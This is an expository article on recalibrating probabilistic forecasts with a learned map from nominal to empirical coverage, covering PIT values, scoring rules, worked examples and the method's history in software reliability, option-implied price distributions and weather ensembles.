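# Recalibrating predictive distributions with a learned map from nominal to empirical coverage

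## How stated probabilities are checked and corrected

Recalibration corrects the probabilities in a forecast without changing the model behind it. It applies to predictive distributions, which give a probability for every range of values that an unknown number, such as next quarter's inflation or tomorrow's wind speed, could take. These probabilities are often wrong in a consistent way. A forecaster may give many intervals a 90% probability and then find that only 70% of them contained the outcome. Recalibration uses past forecasts and outcomes to estimate how often events of each forecast probability happened, then adjusts the probabilities in the next forecast to match. Engineers corrected predictions of software failures this way in the 1980s. The idea later spread to finance and weather forecasting, and since 2018 machine learning researchers have applied it to neural networks.

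### Distributions, quantiles and coverage

Forecasters usually write a predictive distribution as a cumulative distribution function (CDF) F, where F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most y. The inverse function gives the quantile at level τ, written F⁻¹(τ), which is the value below which the forecast puts probability τ. For example, the standard normal distribution N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, has quantiles −1.645 and 1.645 at levels 0.05 and 0.95. A forecaster who issues N(0,1) therefore puts 90% probability on the range between these values, which is called the central 90% prediction interval.

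A 90% interval has a nominal coverage of 90%. Its empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. Measuring it takes many forecasts, since even a perfect forecaster's 90% interval misses one time in ten. The gap between nominal and empirical coverage can be large. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 large language models with access to a news search tool to give a 90% interval for each of 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The models' empirical coverage ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%.

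### The PIT value

Checking coverage at one level tests only part of a predictive distribution. Statisticians check all levels at once with the probability integral transform, or PIT. The PIT value of a forecast is Z = F(Y), the forecast CDF evaluated at the observed outcome Y. A value of 0.5 means that the outcome equaled the forecast median, and 0.99 means that it was far into the upper tail. An outcome falls inside the central 90% interval exactly when its PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Every other central interval has a corresponding range of PIT values, so a record of PIT values is enough to compute the empirical coverage of all of them.

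If the forecast is right, its PIT value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In other words, it has a uniform distribution. To see why, suppose that Y really does have the CDF F, and that F is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for any p between 0 and 1,

P(Z ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p,

which is the CDF of the uniform distribution. Put plainly, outcomes should fall below the forecast's 30% quantile 30% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Forecasts that meet this condition on average, over all of a forecaster's cases, have probabilistic calibration. Machine learning papers often call the same property quantile calibration.

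The assumption that F is continuous matters in practice. A rainfall forecast gives a dry day a nonzero probability, so its CDF jumps at zero. The scores software library's tutorial *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)* simulates such a case, with a perfect forecaster and outcomes that cannot go below zero. The plain formula puts about 19% of the PIT values in the top tenth of the range, so the perfect forecaster appears to predict too low. The standard remedy is to draw the PIT value at random between the CDF's height just below the jump and its height at the jump. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) includes this step in its definition of the PIT.

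### Reading a PIT plot

Two plots show whether PIT values are uniform. Their histogram should be flat, and their empirical CDF, which gives the share of PIT values at or below each p, should follow the diagonal. Each common kind of error produces a distinct pattern in both plots.

| Forecasts | Histogram of PIT values | Empirical CDF of PIT values |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | U-shape, with heaps near 0 and 1 | Above the diagonal in the left half, below it in the right half |
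| Too wide | Hump in the middle | Below the diagonal in the left half, above it in the right half |
| Too high | Heap near 0 | Above the diagonal throughout |
| Too low | Heap near 1 | Below the diagonal throughout |

In the tutorial from scores, simulated outcomes are normal with variance 1 around a mean that changes from case to case. Two forecasters know the mean, but one issues distributions whose standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.3, and the other issues distributions whose standard deviation is too large by the same factor. About 10% of outcomes fall below the narrow forecaster's 5% quantile, compared with 1.6% for the wide forecaster.

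The shapes suggest what is wrong with the forecasts but do not prove it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, write that a U-shape "often" corresponds to forecasts that are too narrow. The qualifier is needed because a forecaster who is too high in half of all cases and too low in the other half will also produce a U-shape, even if every distribution has the right width.

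Chance can also move a coverage curve off the diagonal. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, plots coverage curves for a perfect forecaster, and with ten forecasts they fall far to either side of it. A standard test that wrongly rejects a perfect forecaster 5% of the time allows a gap of up to about 0.14 with 100 forecasts, and about 0.07 with a year of daily ones.

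### Sharpness and scores

Uniform PIT values do not guarantee that a forecast is useful. In the same simulation, one forecaster ignores the changing mean and always issues N(0,2), a normal distribution with variance 2. This matches the long-run distribution of the outcomes, so the PIT values are uniform. But the 90% interval is 4.65 wide, while a forecaster who knows the mean needs only 3.29. The second forecaster is sharper, meaning that its predictive distributions are more concentrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters aim to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

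Scores measure both qualities together. The three that matter most for recalibration are penalties, so lower is better. They are also proper, which means forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

The log score, or negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. It heavily penalizes a forecast that gave the outcome a density near zero.

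The pinball loss scores a single quantile. If the forecast quantile at level τ is q, the loss is τ(y − q) when the outcome y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. The expected loss is lowest when q is the true quantile.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the squared difference between the forecast CDF and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels (*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, 2021), and it is less sensitive to the tails than the log score.

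### The recalibration map

When PIT values are not uniform, their own distribution supplies the correction. Define the recalibration map as

R(p) = P(F(Y) ≤ p).

This is the CDF of the PIT values. Equivalently, R(p) is the true probability that an outcome falls below the forecast's quantile at level p. If R(p) = p everywhere, the forecasts are already calibrated. Otherwise, replace the forecast CDF F(y) by R(F(y)). When R is continuous and strictly increasing, the corrected forecast has uniform PIT values, and the proof takes two lines:

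P(R(F(Y)) ≤ u) = P(F(Y) ≤ R⁻¹(u))

= R(R⁻¹(u)) = u.

The first line uses the fact that R is increasing, and the second is the definition of R. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) gives the argument in this form. The argument assumes little about F, so the corrected forecasts are probabilistically calibrated however bad the original ones are.

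In practice, the forecaster has to estimate R from a calibration set, a collection of forecasts and their outcomes. The simplest estimate of R(p) is the share of PIT values in that set that are at most p. A common alternative is isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function by least squares.

The corrected CDF at a value y is R(F(y)). Solving R(F(y)) = τ for y gives the corrected quantile at level τ, which is the old quantile at level R⁻¹(τ). It is easy to mix up R and R⁻¹ when making these corrections.

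Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, illustrate the CDF direction. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the forecast's 95% quantile, then R(0.95) = 0.80, and the value labelled 95% should be relabelled 80%. The quantile direction suits a user who has fixed the probability and wants the range. *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (2026), a study of brain activity estimated from magnetic and electrical recordings, applies it to credible regions, the Bayesian counterpart of prediction intervals. The size of these regions depends on a quantile of the chi-squared distribution. The procedure fits an isotonic function from nominal to empirical coverage, then inverts it numerically to find the nominal level that gives the coverage the user wants.

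### A worked example

Suppose the forecast is always N(0, 1) but the outcomes follow N(0, 1.5²), so the forecasts are too narrow. The nominal 90% interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645, which is only ±1.097 true standard deviations, so it contains about 73% of outcomes.

The map in this case is R(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/1.5), which gives R(0.05) = 0.136 and R(0.95) = 0.864. Outcomes therefore fall below the forecast's 5% quantile 13.6% of the time, and above its 95% quantile equally often. On a PIT plot, the curve lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which shows that the forecasts are too narrow.

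The lower end of the corrected 90% interval is the old quantile below which 5% of outcomes fall. Its level is R⁻¹(0.05) = Φ(1.5 × (−1.645)) = 0.0068. The corrected interval therefore runs from the old 0.68% quantile to the old 99.32% quantile, or from about −2.47 to 2.47, and contains 90% of outcomes. Applying R instead of R⁻¹ by mistake would give the old quantiles at levels R(0.05) and R(0.95), which are ±1.10. That interval is narrower than the uncorrected one and contains about 54% of outcomes.

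The map also corrects the whole distribution, since the new CDF, R(F(y)) = Φ(y/1.5), is the true one. The expected log score falls from 2.04 to 1.82, and the expected CRPS from 0.874 to 0.846. No other map could give a better expected log score. Wu and Griffin (2026) show in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* that the best possible map is the CDF of the PIT values, and that the largest possible gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from uniform, here 0.22. Recalibration can therefore improve the log score very little when forecasts are already nearly calibrated.

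The example is easier than most real cases because every forecast errs in the same way, the error never changes, and R is known exactly.

### What the proof leaves open

Without those conveniences, a forecaster who wants to use the map has to ask which data to fit it on, whether past errors resemble future ones, and whether correct coverage on average is enough. Much of the method's history consists of attempts to answer these questions.

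Fitting the map to the model's own training cases needs no extra data, but it is risky. A flexible model fits its training cases more closely than it will fit new ones, so the PIT values on the training data can look uniform while those on new data do not. A map fitted to the training values then corrects too little. Kuleshov and colleagues advise using a separate calibration set. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, reserved 15% of each of their 57 datasets for calibration, which left those cases unavailable for training the model.

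The probability in the definition of R must also describe future cases. That is reasonable if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, but forecasts made over time often fail this condition. Suppose that, in the example above, outcomes become less variable after the forecaster has fitted the map, and now follow N(0,1). The original forecasts are now exactly right, and the correction makes them worse. The corrected "90%" interval of ±2.47 contains 98.6% of outcomes, and the expected log score rises from 1.42 to 1.55. Wu and Griffin point out that a map estimated once corrects the average error over the sample, so it is inaccurate in every period whose error differs from that average.

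Conditional coverage is coverage within a group of cases, such as those with similar inputs. Even within a single period, it can be poor in every group while overall coverage looks fine. In the tests by Qin and Andriushchenko, most models' 90% intervals contained more than 80% of true answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Auto-calibration is a stricter standard than probabilistic calibration. It requires that among all cases with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Gneiting and Resin prove that auto-calibration implies probabilistic calibration and show by counterexample that the converse fails.

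In a variation on the worked example, half of all days are calm and half are stormy. The forecaster issues N(0,1) on calm days, when the true standard deviation is 0.5, and N(0,2²) on stormy days, when it is 3. The 90% intervals contain 99.9% of outcomes on calm days and 73% on stormy ones, or 86% overall. Recalibration widens every interval to bring overall coverage to exactly 90%, but coverage is then almost 100% on calm days and still only 80% on stormy ones. No single function from old probabilities to new ones can correct both groups, because the calm-day forecasts need narrowing and the stormy-day forecasts need widening.

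## Learning the map from past forecasts: software reliability and finance, 1984–1999

In the 1980s, researchers at City University London wanted to predict when a program under test would next fail. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the bug and run it again, which gives them a series of execution times between failures. A software reliability model uses the times so far to produce a predictive distribution for the next one. The Jelinski–Moranda model, for example, assumes that the program starts with an unknown number of bugs, that each bug adds the same amount to the failure rate, and that testers remove one bug after each failure.

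*Software Reliability Prediction*, Chan's 1986 doctoral thesis at City University, cites a 1981 survey that counted more than 40 software reliability models. Chan applied nine of them to System 1, a record of 136 failures. At the 100th failure, the models' median predictions for the time to the next failure ranged from 534 to 1,729 units of running time. Developers could not know beforehand which model would suit their program, so the City researchers ran several side by side and compared their track records.

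### Judging a model by its record

The comparison drew on the statistician Philip Dawid's "prequential" (predictive and sequential) approach, which he set out in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). This approach judges a forecaster only by the sequence of predictions issued and the outcomes that followed, regardless of the model behind them. Each forecast is made without using the outcome it predicts. Dawid explains in the tutorial *Prequential Analysis* that this prevents the over-optimistic results that come from testing a method on the data used to develop it.

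If every forecast in the sequence equals the true distribution given the past, the PIT values are independent and uniform. Chan checks these two properties with two plots. The u-plot is the empirical CDF of the PIT values, which software researchers wrote as u. Its largest vertical distance from the diagonal, the Kolmogorov distance, measures miscalibration.

The u-plot ignores the order of the forecasts. A model that predicts failure times that are too long in the first half of testing and too short in the second can have a perfect u-plot, because the errors cancel. The y-plot checks for such trends. It converts each PIT value to −ln(1 − u), which should follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and adds up the results in order. Dividing each running total by the final one gives values that should again look uniform. If the early PIT values are too small and the later ones too large,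 the running total lags at first and the plot bends away from the diagonal.

### Turning the u-plot into a correction

In 1984, Keiller and Littlewood proposed using the u-plot to repair the next forecast. They called this adaptive modelling. Let F̂ᵢ be the model's CDF for the i-th failure time and Fᵢ the true one. When F̂ᵢ is continuous and strictly increasing, some function Gᵢ links the two:

Fᵢ(t) = Gᵢ(F̂ᵢ(t)).

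Gᵢ is the recalibration map for that one prediction. It involves no assumption so far, but nobody can estimate it from a single outcome. Keiller and Littlewood therefore assumed that the model's errors persist, so that Gᵢ changes little from one prediction to the next. The u-plot of earlier predictions then estimates the current map. This is the stationarity assumption in its first form, and the procedure at each stage follows from it:

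1. Use the y-plot to check that the errors in past predictions show no trend.
2. Build the map from the PIT values of all earlier predictions.
3. Fit the model to the failure times so far and compute its CDF for the next time.
4. Apply the map to that CDF. After the next failure, add the PIT value of the uncorrected forecast to the record and start again.

If a program tends to fail sooner than a model predicts, the map raises the probability of an early failure in the next forecast. Because the procedure uses only past data, the corrected forecasts are also a sequence of predictions, and users can judge them with the same plots as the originals.

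Keiller and Littlewood also tried building the map from past PIT values that they had all recomputed with the model's latest parameters, which rest on more data. The results were worse. Chan explains that these PIT values do not record real predictive errors, since the latest parameters already reflect the outcomes. A map fitted to a model's own training cases has the same weakness.

An example that Chan credits to D. R. Miller shows how miscalibration can arise even when the shape of the distribution is right. Suppose that failure times are exponential and that the failure rate is constant over a short stretch. A forecaster averages the last two times, a and b, and issues an exponential distribution with that mean, so that F̂(t) = 1 − exp(−2t/(a + b)). Two observations give only a rough estimate of the rate, but the forecast treats it as exact. The CDF of the PIT values is

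R(u) = 1 − 4/(2 − ln(1 − u))².

At u = 0.9, R(u) is 0.78, so 22% of failure times exceed the forecast's 90% quantile. Applying R to the forecast gives the corrected CDF 1 − (1 + t/(a + b))⁻², which has a heavier tail than the original and uniform PIT values.

On System 1, this corrected forecaster had a Kolmogorov distance of 0.076, smaller than any of the nine models. But its total log score over 101 predictions was 790.8, worse than the nine models' scores of 761.4 to 770.7. Its forecasts depend on only two failure times, so they swing widely from one prediction to the next. Chan therefore used the log score to detect noise that could not be seen in either plot. Software researchers called this score the prequential likelihood when they left it as a product of densities.

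### Why the density needs a smooth map

Keiller and Littlewood's joined-up map connects the points of the u-plot with straight lines. In Chan's tests on System 1, it reduced the Kolmogorov distance from 0.205 to 0.119 for the Jelinski–Moranda model and from 0.150 to 0.089 for the Littlewood–Verrall model. On a longer record called SS3, with 278 failures, it more than halved the distance for all nine models, though four still failed a 5% test of uniformity.

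Despite the improved plots, the log scores on System 1 became worse for all nine models, by 12 to 31 in total over 86 predictions. Chan traced this to the density of the corrected forecasts, f̂(t)·g(F̂(t)), where f̂ is the model's density and g is the slope of the map. With n past PIT values, the joined-up map rises by 1/(n + 1) between neighbors, so its slope is 1/((n + 1)d) if they are a distance d apart. Two values that happen to lie close together therefore create a tall spike in the forecast density, and a wide gap creates a trough. More data do not help, because every new PIT value splits a gap into two smaller ones.

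This penalty is easy to calculate when the model is already calibrated. A new PIT value is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one, and the corrected density is too low in wide gaps. Averaged over all possible gaps, the joined-up map raises the expected log score by about 0.42 per prediction, regardless of the record's length. The BAe record comes close to this case, because most of the nine models had small Kolmogorov distances on it before recalibration. The formula predicts a total increase of 47 over its 112 predictions, and the actual increases ranged from 29 to 45.

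The spikes in the density hardly harm coverage, because the CDF has none. The joined-up map is therefore adequate for intervals but needs smoothing for densities.

Chan replaced the straight lines with a parametric spline, a smooth curve whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are each a cubic spline (a chain of smoothly joined cubic pieces). Chan fitted both splines to the points of the u-plot by least squares, with constraints that make the curve rise from (0,0) to (1,1). Chan also considered the simpler two-parameter beta distribution but doubted that it could follow the shapes in the data.

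### Where the correction helped and where it failed

The table gives results for Goel–Okumoto, one of the nine models. It resembles Jelinski–Moranda but treats the number of bugs as random. The Kolmogorov distances are for the uncorrected forecasts and for the forecasts that use the spline. Lower is better in every column of scores.

| Data set | Predictions | Kolmogorov distance, before → after | Log score, uncorrected | Log score, joined-up map | Log score, spline |
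|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 86 | 0.177 → 0.128 | 667.3 | 694.0 | 663.3 |
| System 2 | 31 | 0.218 → 0.175 | 284.3 | 288.2 | 284.6 |
| System 3 | 18 | 0.271 → 0.270 | 172.8 | 177.5 | 174.5 |
| System 4 | 30 | 0.133 → 0.155 | 239.4 | 254.3 | 241.8 |
| System 6 | 38 | 0.281 → 0.085 | 208.2 | 207.2 | 200.2 |
| SS3 | 173 | 0.271 → 0.078 | 2300.1 | 2272.0 | 2210.4 |
| BAe | 112 | 0.070 → 0.073 | 637.4 | 676.4 | 644.3 |

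Recalibration helped most clearly on SS3, where it improved the total log score by about 90 for seven of the nine models and by about 50 for the other two. On System 1 the spline improved all nine models by smaller amounts and brought their predictions closer together. At the 100th failure, the corrected medians ranged from 715 to 1,509, a range about two-thirds as wide as the original.

On BAe, the spline made all nine models slightly worse. They had little bias to remove, so the spline mainly added noise from estimating the map. Similarly, on System 3, the models that already had good u-plots lost accuracy, while three pessimistic models with good y-plots gained.

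The stationarity assumption failed on System 4. Most models had poor y-plots because their PIT values tended to be too small early in the record and too large later. The u-plots looked good throughout because the early and late errors canceled. A map estimated from the early errors corrects in the wrong direction after the errors change sign, and it recovers only when enough new PIT values outweigh the old ones. Only one of the nine models gained from the correction, and it remained far behind the best ones.

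Recalibration sometimes helped even when the y-plot was poor. On System 6, the y-plots failed because of one exceptionally long failure time near the end of the record, but the correction improved seven of the nine models. Chan concludes that users should look for a trend in the plot itself instead of relying on its distance from the diagonal.

A learned map cannot repair some forecasts. On System 3, the Jelinski–Moranda model estimated at 12 of 28 stages that no bugs remained, so it gave zero probability to a failure at any finite time. The program then failed again, which makes the PIT value 0 and the log score infinite. The joined-up map cut the model's Kolmogorov distance from 0.704 to 0.329, but when the model predicts no more failures, the corrected forecast only splits its probability between an immediate failure and none at all, so it gives a developer no information about when the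 next failure is likely. Such forecasts violate the continuity condition in the general proof, and a map cannot restore the detail that a degenerate distribution lacks.

Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990) presented the method in *Recalibrating software reliability models* and reported simulations in which it improved predictions. Simulations allow predictions to be compared directly with the true distribution, which is unknown for real failure data. In a typical test from Brocklehurst's 1995 thesis, *Software Reliability Prediction*, one model generates 101 failure times and a different model, correct or not, predicts them. Brocklehurst recommends running several models with and without recalibration and choosing by their past performance, and suggests that simple models may predict as well as sophisticated ones after recalibration.

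### Probabilities from option prices

Agricultural economists reached the same correction by another route. Fackler and King, in *The Evaluation of Probability Distributions with Special Emphasis on Price Distributions*, wanted to give farmers cheap, up-to-date probabilities for crop and livestock prices, and they took them from the options market. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed strike price x, so it pays x − Y if the final price Y is below x and nothing otherwise. Its price, adjusted for interest, is

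V(x) = ∫₀ˣ G(y) dy,

where G is the CDF of the final price that the market's option prices imply. The slope of V is therefore G. For two neighboring strike prices x₁ and x₂, the ratio (V(x₂) − V(x₁))/(x₂ − x₁) approximates G somewhere between them, and a series of strikes traces out the whole distribution.

G is a risk-adjusted distribution, so it can differ from the frequencies of actual prices even if the market works well. Fackler and King propose correcting G to H(G(x)), where H, which they call the calibration function, is the recalibration map. They estimate H by fitting a beta distribution. Two parameters are about as many as their data could support, since they had 13 cattle contracts and 12 soybean contracts from 1985 to early 1987.

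The cattle forecasts passed every test of uniformity, but with 13 outcomes a standard 5% test allows a gap of about 0.36 between the u-plot and the diagonal, so the tests could reveal only large errors. The soybean forecasts failed several tests even with 12 outcomes. Eight weeks before the options expired, the fitted beta distribution for the most accurate way of deriving G had parameters 2.3 and 3.3. Its density peaks in the middle, which means the forecasts were too wide, and all 12 final prices fell below the forecast's 66% quantile. *Calibration of Option-Based Probability Assessments in Agricultural Commodity Markets* (Fackler and King, 1990), a later study of four commodities, found that the corn and live cattle forecasts were reliable, the soybean forecasts again overstated volatility, and the hog forecasts were too low.

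Fackler and King used H mainly to diagnose errors and did not test corrected forecasts on new contracts. They warned that H may not be stable, especially if forecasters learn from their past performance. If traders notice an error and correct it themselves, an old map would correct it a second time.

### The right dynamics with the wrong shape

Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1998), in *Real-Time Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation and Calibration*, worked out a condition under which one map is enough. They credit the basic idea to Fackler and King, and their references include no work on software reliability. Their version uses densities. Let p(y) be the forecast density for a return y, z = P(y) its PIT value, and q the density of the PIT values. Differentiating the corrected CDF by the chain rule gives

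f(y) = p(y)·q(z).

If outcomes land in some part of the forecast distribution twice as often as the forecast predicts, q is 2 there and the corrected density is twice the original.

The formula holds exactly for any single period if f is the true density given all past information and q is the density of that period's PIT value. A forecaster who estimates q from earlier periods needs the PIT values to be independent and identically distributed. They need not be uniform, since the correction removes any non-uniformity.

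Diebold and colleagues prove that one common kind of error satisfies this requirement. Suppose that returns follow

yₜ = μₜ + σₜεₜ,

where the mean μₜ and the volatility σₜ change over time and the shocks εₜ are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The forecaster gets μₜ and σₜ right but assumes the wrong distribution for the shocks, with CDF P. The PIT value is then

zₜ = P((yₜ − μₜ)/σₜ) = P(εₜ).

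The changing mean and volatility cancel, so each PIT value is the same fixed function of an independent draw. The PIT values are therefore independent and identically distributed, and in this case the map recovers the true distribution of each return, a stronger result than correct coverage on average.

Suppose shocks follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, which has heavier tails than the normal. A forecaster who assumes normal shocks with the right volatility will see returns fall below the forecast's 1% quantile about 1.5% of the time. This rate is the same on quiet and turbulent days, so a single map can correct both. The earlier example of calm and stormy days violates the condition because that forecaster misjudged how much the volatility changed.

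The condition also gives a way to forecast when the shape of the distribution is unknown. Analysts can fit a volatility model as if the shocks were normal, which under standard conditions still recovers the volatility parameters in large samples. They then make normal forecasts, which they know have the wrong shape, and use the map to correct them. Diebold and colleagues suggest this for returns over several periods, whose distribution has no known formula even if each single-period return is normal.

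### Estimating q near its edges

The tails matter most in risk management, and q is hardest to estimate there. The usual smoothing method, a kernel density estimator, replaces each data point with a small bump and adds up the bumps. PIT values lie in [0,1], but bumps near 0 and 1 extend past those limits, so the estimate at each endpoint is only about half the true density. If the forecasts were already calibrated, recalibrating them with this estimate would roughly halve the forecast density in the extreme tails and so understate the chance of a very large loss.

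Diebold and colleagues found that a plain histogram avoided the problem and worked better in their trials. They also noted that the forecaster can skip the density and apply the empirical CDF of the PIT values directly. This CDF equals 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 and requires no choice of smoothing. They used histograms to display errors and empirical CDFs to correct them. The spikes that had troubled the software researchers did not affect their results, because they judged the corrected forecasts by plots and did not compute log scores.

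### Exchange rates in 1996

Their test used half-hourly returns on the German mark and the Japanese yen against the US dollar throughout 1996, a total of 12,575 observations. They removed weekends, short-run predictability in the mean and the regular daily cycle in volatility. The forecasts came from RiskMetrics, a method from the bank J. P. Morgan that was a popular benchmark for risk managers. It assumes normal returns and updates the variance by

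σ²ₜ = λσ²ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)y²ₜ₋₁,

with the same decay factor λ for both currencies and for their covariance. Diebold and colleagues split each joint forecast into a forecast for one currency and a forecast for the other given the first, so that each part had its own series of PIT values.

With the usual λ of 0.95, the PIT histograms were not flat, and the squared PIT values were correlated over time, which showed that the estimated volatility adapted too slowly. A map could address only the first problem, so the researchers used the data from January to June to find the λ that made the PIT values look most nearly independent, which was 0.83. At that value, the weight of a past return halves in under two hours of trading, compared with almost seven hours at 0.95. The correlation nearly disappeared in the July to December data as well, but the histograms still showed that the normal distribution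 was wrong.

They then built the map from the PIT values of the first half of the year and tested it on forecasts for the second half, with more than 6,000 forecasts in each half. The histograms became much flatter, and the correlations stayed low. The test was a favorable one, since it covered two heavily traded currencies over a single year, and the researchers judged the improvement by eye. Because a map might not stay accurate, they proposed as a next step monitoring the cumulative sum of the PIT values in real time, so that a forecaster would notice when the forecasts began to fail.

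## Weather forecasting and the definitions of calibration, 1997–2013

Weather services faced the same problem with ensemble forecasts. In the 1990s they began to run their numerical models many times for the same day, starting each run from a slightly different estimate of the current atmosphere. Forecasters call the set of runs an ensemble and treat its members as a sample from the predictive distribution. If 12 of 15 runs produce rain, the simplest forecast is an 80% chance of rain. But ensemble members are often too similar, so the real weather falls outside the range of the ensemble more often than it should.

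### Reweighting an ensemble by its past ranks

Meteorologists check an ensemble by finding the observation's rank among its sorted members. With n members there are n + 1 possible ranks, from below the smallest member to above the largest. If the observation behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the members, every rank is equally likely, so a histogram of the ranks over many forecasts should be flat. Forecasters interpret the histogram's shape as they would that of a PIT histogram. Three research groups independently proposed this rank histogram in 1996 and 1997.

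Even a perfect ensemble, whose members are drawn from the true distribution, needs some correction because a finite sample misses part of that distribution. With n members, the observation falls below the i-th smallest with probability i/(n + 1), while counting members gives i/n. With 15 members, the observation falls outside the ensemble's range with probability 2/16 (12.5%), but counting members gives this zero probability. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, use this case to show that a random sample from the true distribution can still be a miscalibrated forecast.

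Two meteorologists turned the histogram into a correction. Hamill and Colucci (1997), in *Verification of Eta-RSM Short-Range Ensemble Forecasts*, studied a prototype ensemble of 15 members on 15 days between September 1995 and January 1996. Ten members came from a version of the Eta weather model with an 80-kilometer grid, and five came from another model, the regional spectral model. Their method replaces the equal weight of each rank with the share of past observations that had that rank. Let x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ be the sorted members and r₁, …, rₙ₊₁ the past rank frequencies. For a threshold t between xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁, the corrected probability of at most t is

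P(Y ≤ t) = r₁ + … + rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ (t − xᵢ)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ).

Suppose five ensemble members predict 2, 5, 6, 9 and 14 mm of rain. In the past, 30% of observations fell below the smallest member, 30% fell above the largest, and 10% fell in each of the four gaps. The corrected probability of at most 10 mm is 0.60 + 0.10 × (10 − 9)/(14 − 9) = 0.62, so the chance of more than 10 mm is 38%. Weighting the six ranks equally would give 30%, and counting the members above 10 mm would give 20%.

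The running total r₁ + … + rᵢ estimates the recalibration map R at the nominal level i/(n + 1), and the straight lines between members match those of Keiller and Littlewood's joined-up map. The formula does not describe the 30% of probability above 14 mm, so the forecaster has to assume a shape for the tail there.

In 1998, Hamill and Colucci compared corrected ensemble forecasts of precipitation with the statistical forecasts that the US National Weather Service derived from an older model. Over 13 days, the corrected ensemble was more skillful at every precipitation threshold except the lowest, which was any measurable rain. But distributions that depended only on the ensemble mean scored as well as distributions whose width followed the ensemble's spread. The reweighting had corrected the average width of the forecasts, but the ensemble's spread did not help distinguish uncertain days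 from predictable ones.

### Flat histograms from wrong forecasts

In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, Hamill (2001) showed that unreliable ensembles can also produce a flat histogram. In Hamill's example, some forecasts are too high, some too low and some too wide. The biased forecasts together make a U-shape, the overly wide ones make a hump, and in the right proportions the two shapes cancel.

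Gneiting and colleagues built a simulation around this example. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ from N(0,1) and then draws the outcome from N(μ,1). The number μ stands for everything a forecaster could know about the current weather. Four forecasters each issue a distribution for the outcome.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
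|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | ½N(μ, 1) + ½N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is 1 or −1 at random | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | N(μ − ½, 1), N(μ + ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), each a third of the time | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

All four PIT histograms look flat. Hamill's forecaster is the only one of the four whose PIT values are not exactly uniform in theory. Its recalibration map is

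R(p) = ⅓[Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ½) + Φ(1.3 Φ⁻¹(p)) + Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ½)],

which never differs from p by more than 0.0032. A standard 5% test would need about 180,000 independent forecasts before its threshold fell to a gap that small.

The unfocused forecaster's coverage errors at τ = 1 and τ = −1 cancel exactly. Let x be the number that solves ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] = p. When τ is 1, the forecast's quantile at level p is μ + x, and the outcome falls below it with probability Φ(x). When τ is −1, the quantile is μ + x − 1, and the probability is Φ(x − 1). By the definition of x, these two probabilities average to p. At the median, the outcome falls below the forecast 69% of the time when τ is 1 and 31% of the time when τ is −1. Despite this cancellation, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) finds that the unfocused forecaster is miscalibrated in the tails.

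### Why the learned map cannot help these forecasters

In the simplest case, the climatological forecaster, the PIT values are already uniform, so the recalibration map is R(p) = p and the forecast does not change. The ideal forecaster's log score is better by ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, and recalibration does not reduce this gap. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the gap entirely to the information behind each forecast, since only the ideal forecaster uses μ.

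The map for the unfocused forecaster is also the identity. For Hamill's forecaster, the best possible map would improve the expected log score by only about 0.001, although the forecasts score 0.11 worse than the ideal ones. Both forecasters know μ but misuse it. A map from probability to probability cannot correct this, because it applies the same adjustment whether the day's forecast is too high, too low or too wide.

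The paper also describes a sign-biased forecaster, who issues N(−μ, 1) and so gets the direction of every departure from the average wrong. This forecaster is marginally calibrated, meaning that the average of all the forecast CDFs matches the CDF of all the outcomes, but the PIT values are far from uniform. Recalibration turns the forecast into N(−μ, 5), which has uniform PIT values and improves the expected log score from 3.42 to 2.22. Always issuing N(0, 2) would still score better, at 1.77. The recalibrated forecast also loses marginal calibration, because the average of the corrected forecasts has variance 6 and the outcomes have variance 2.

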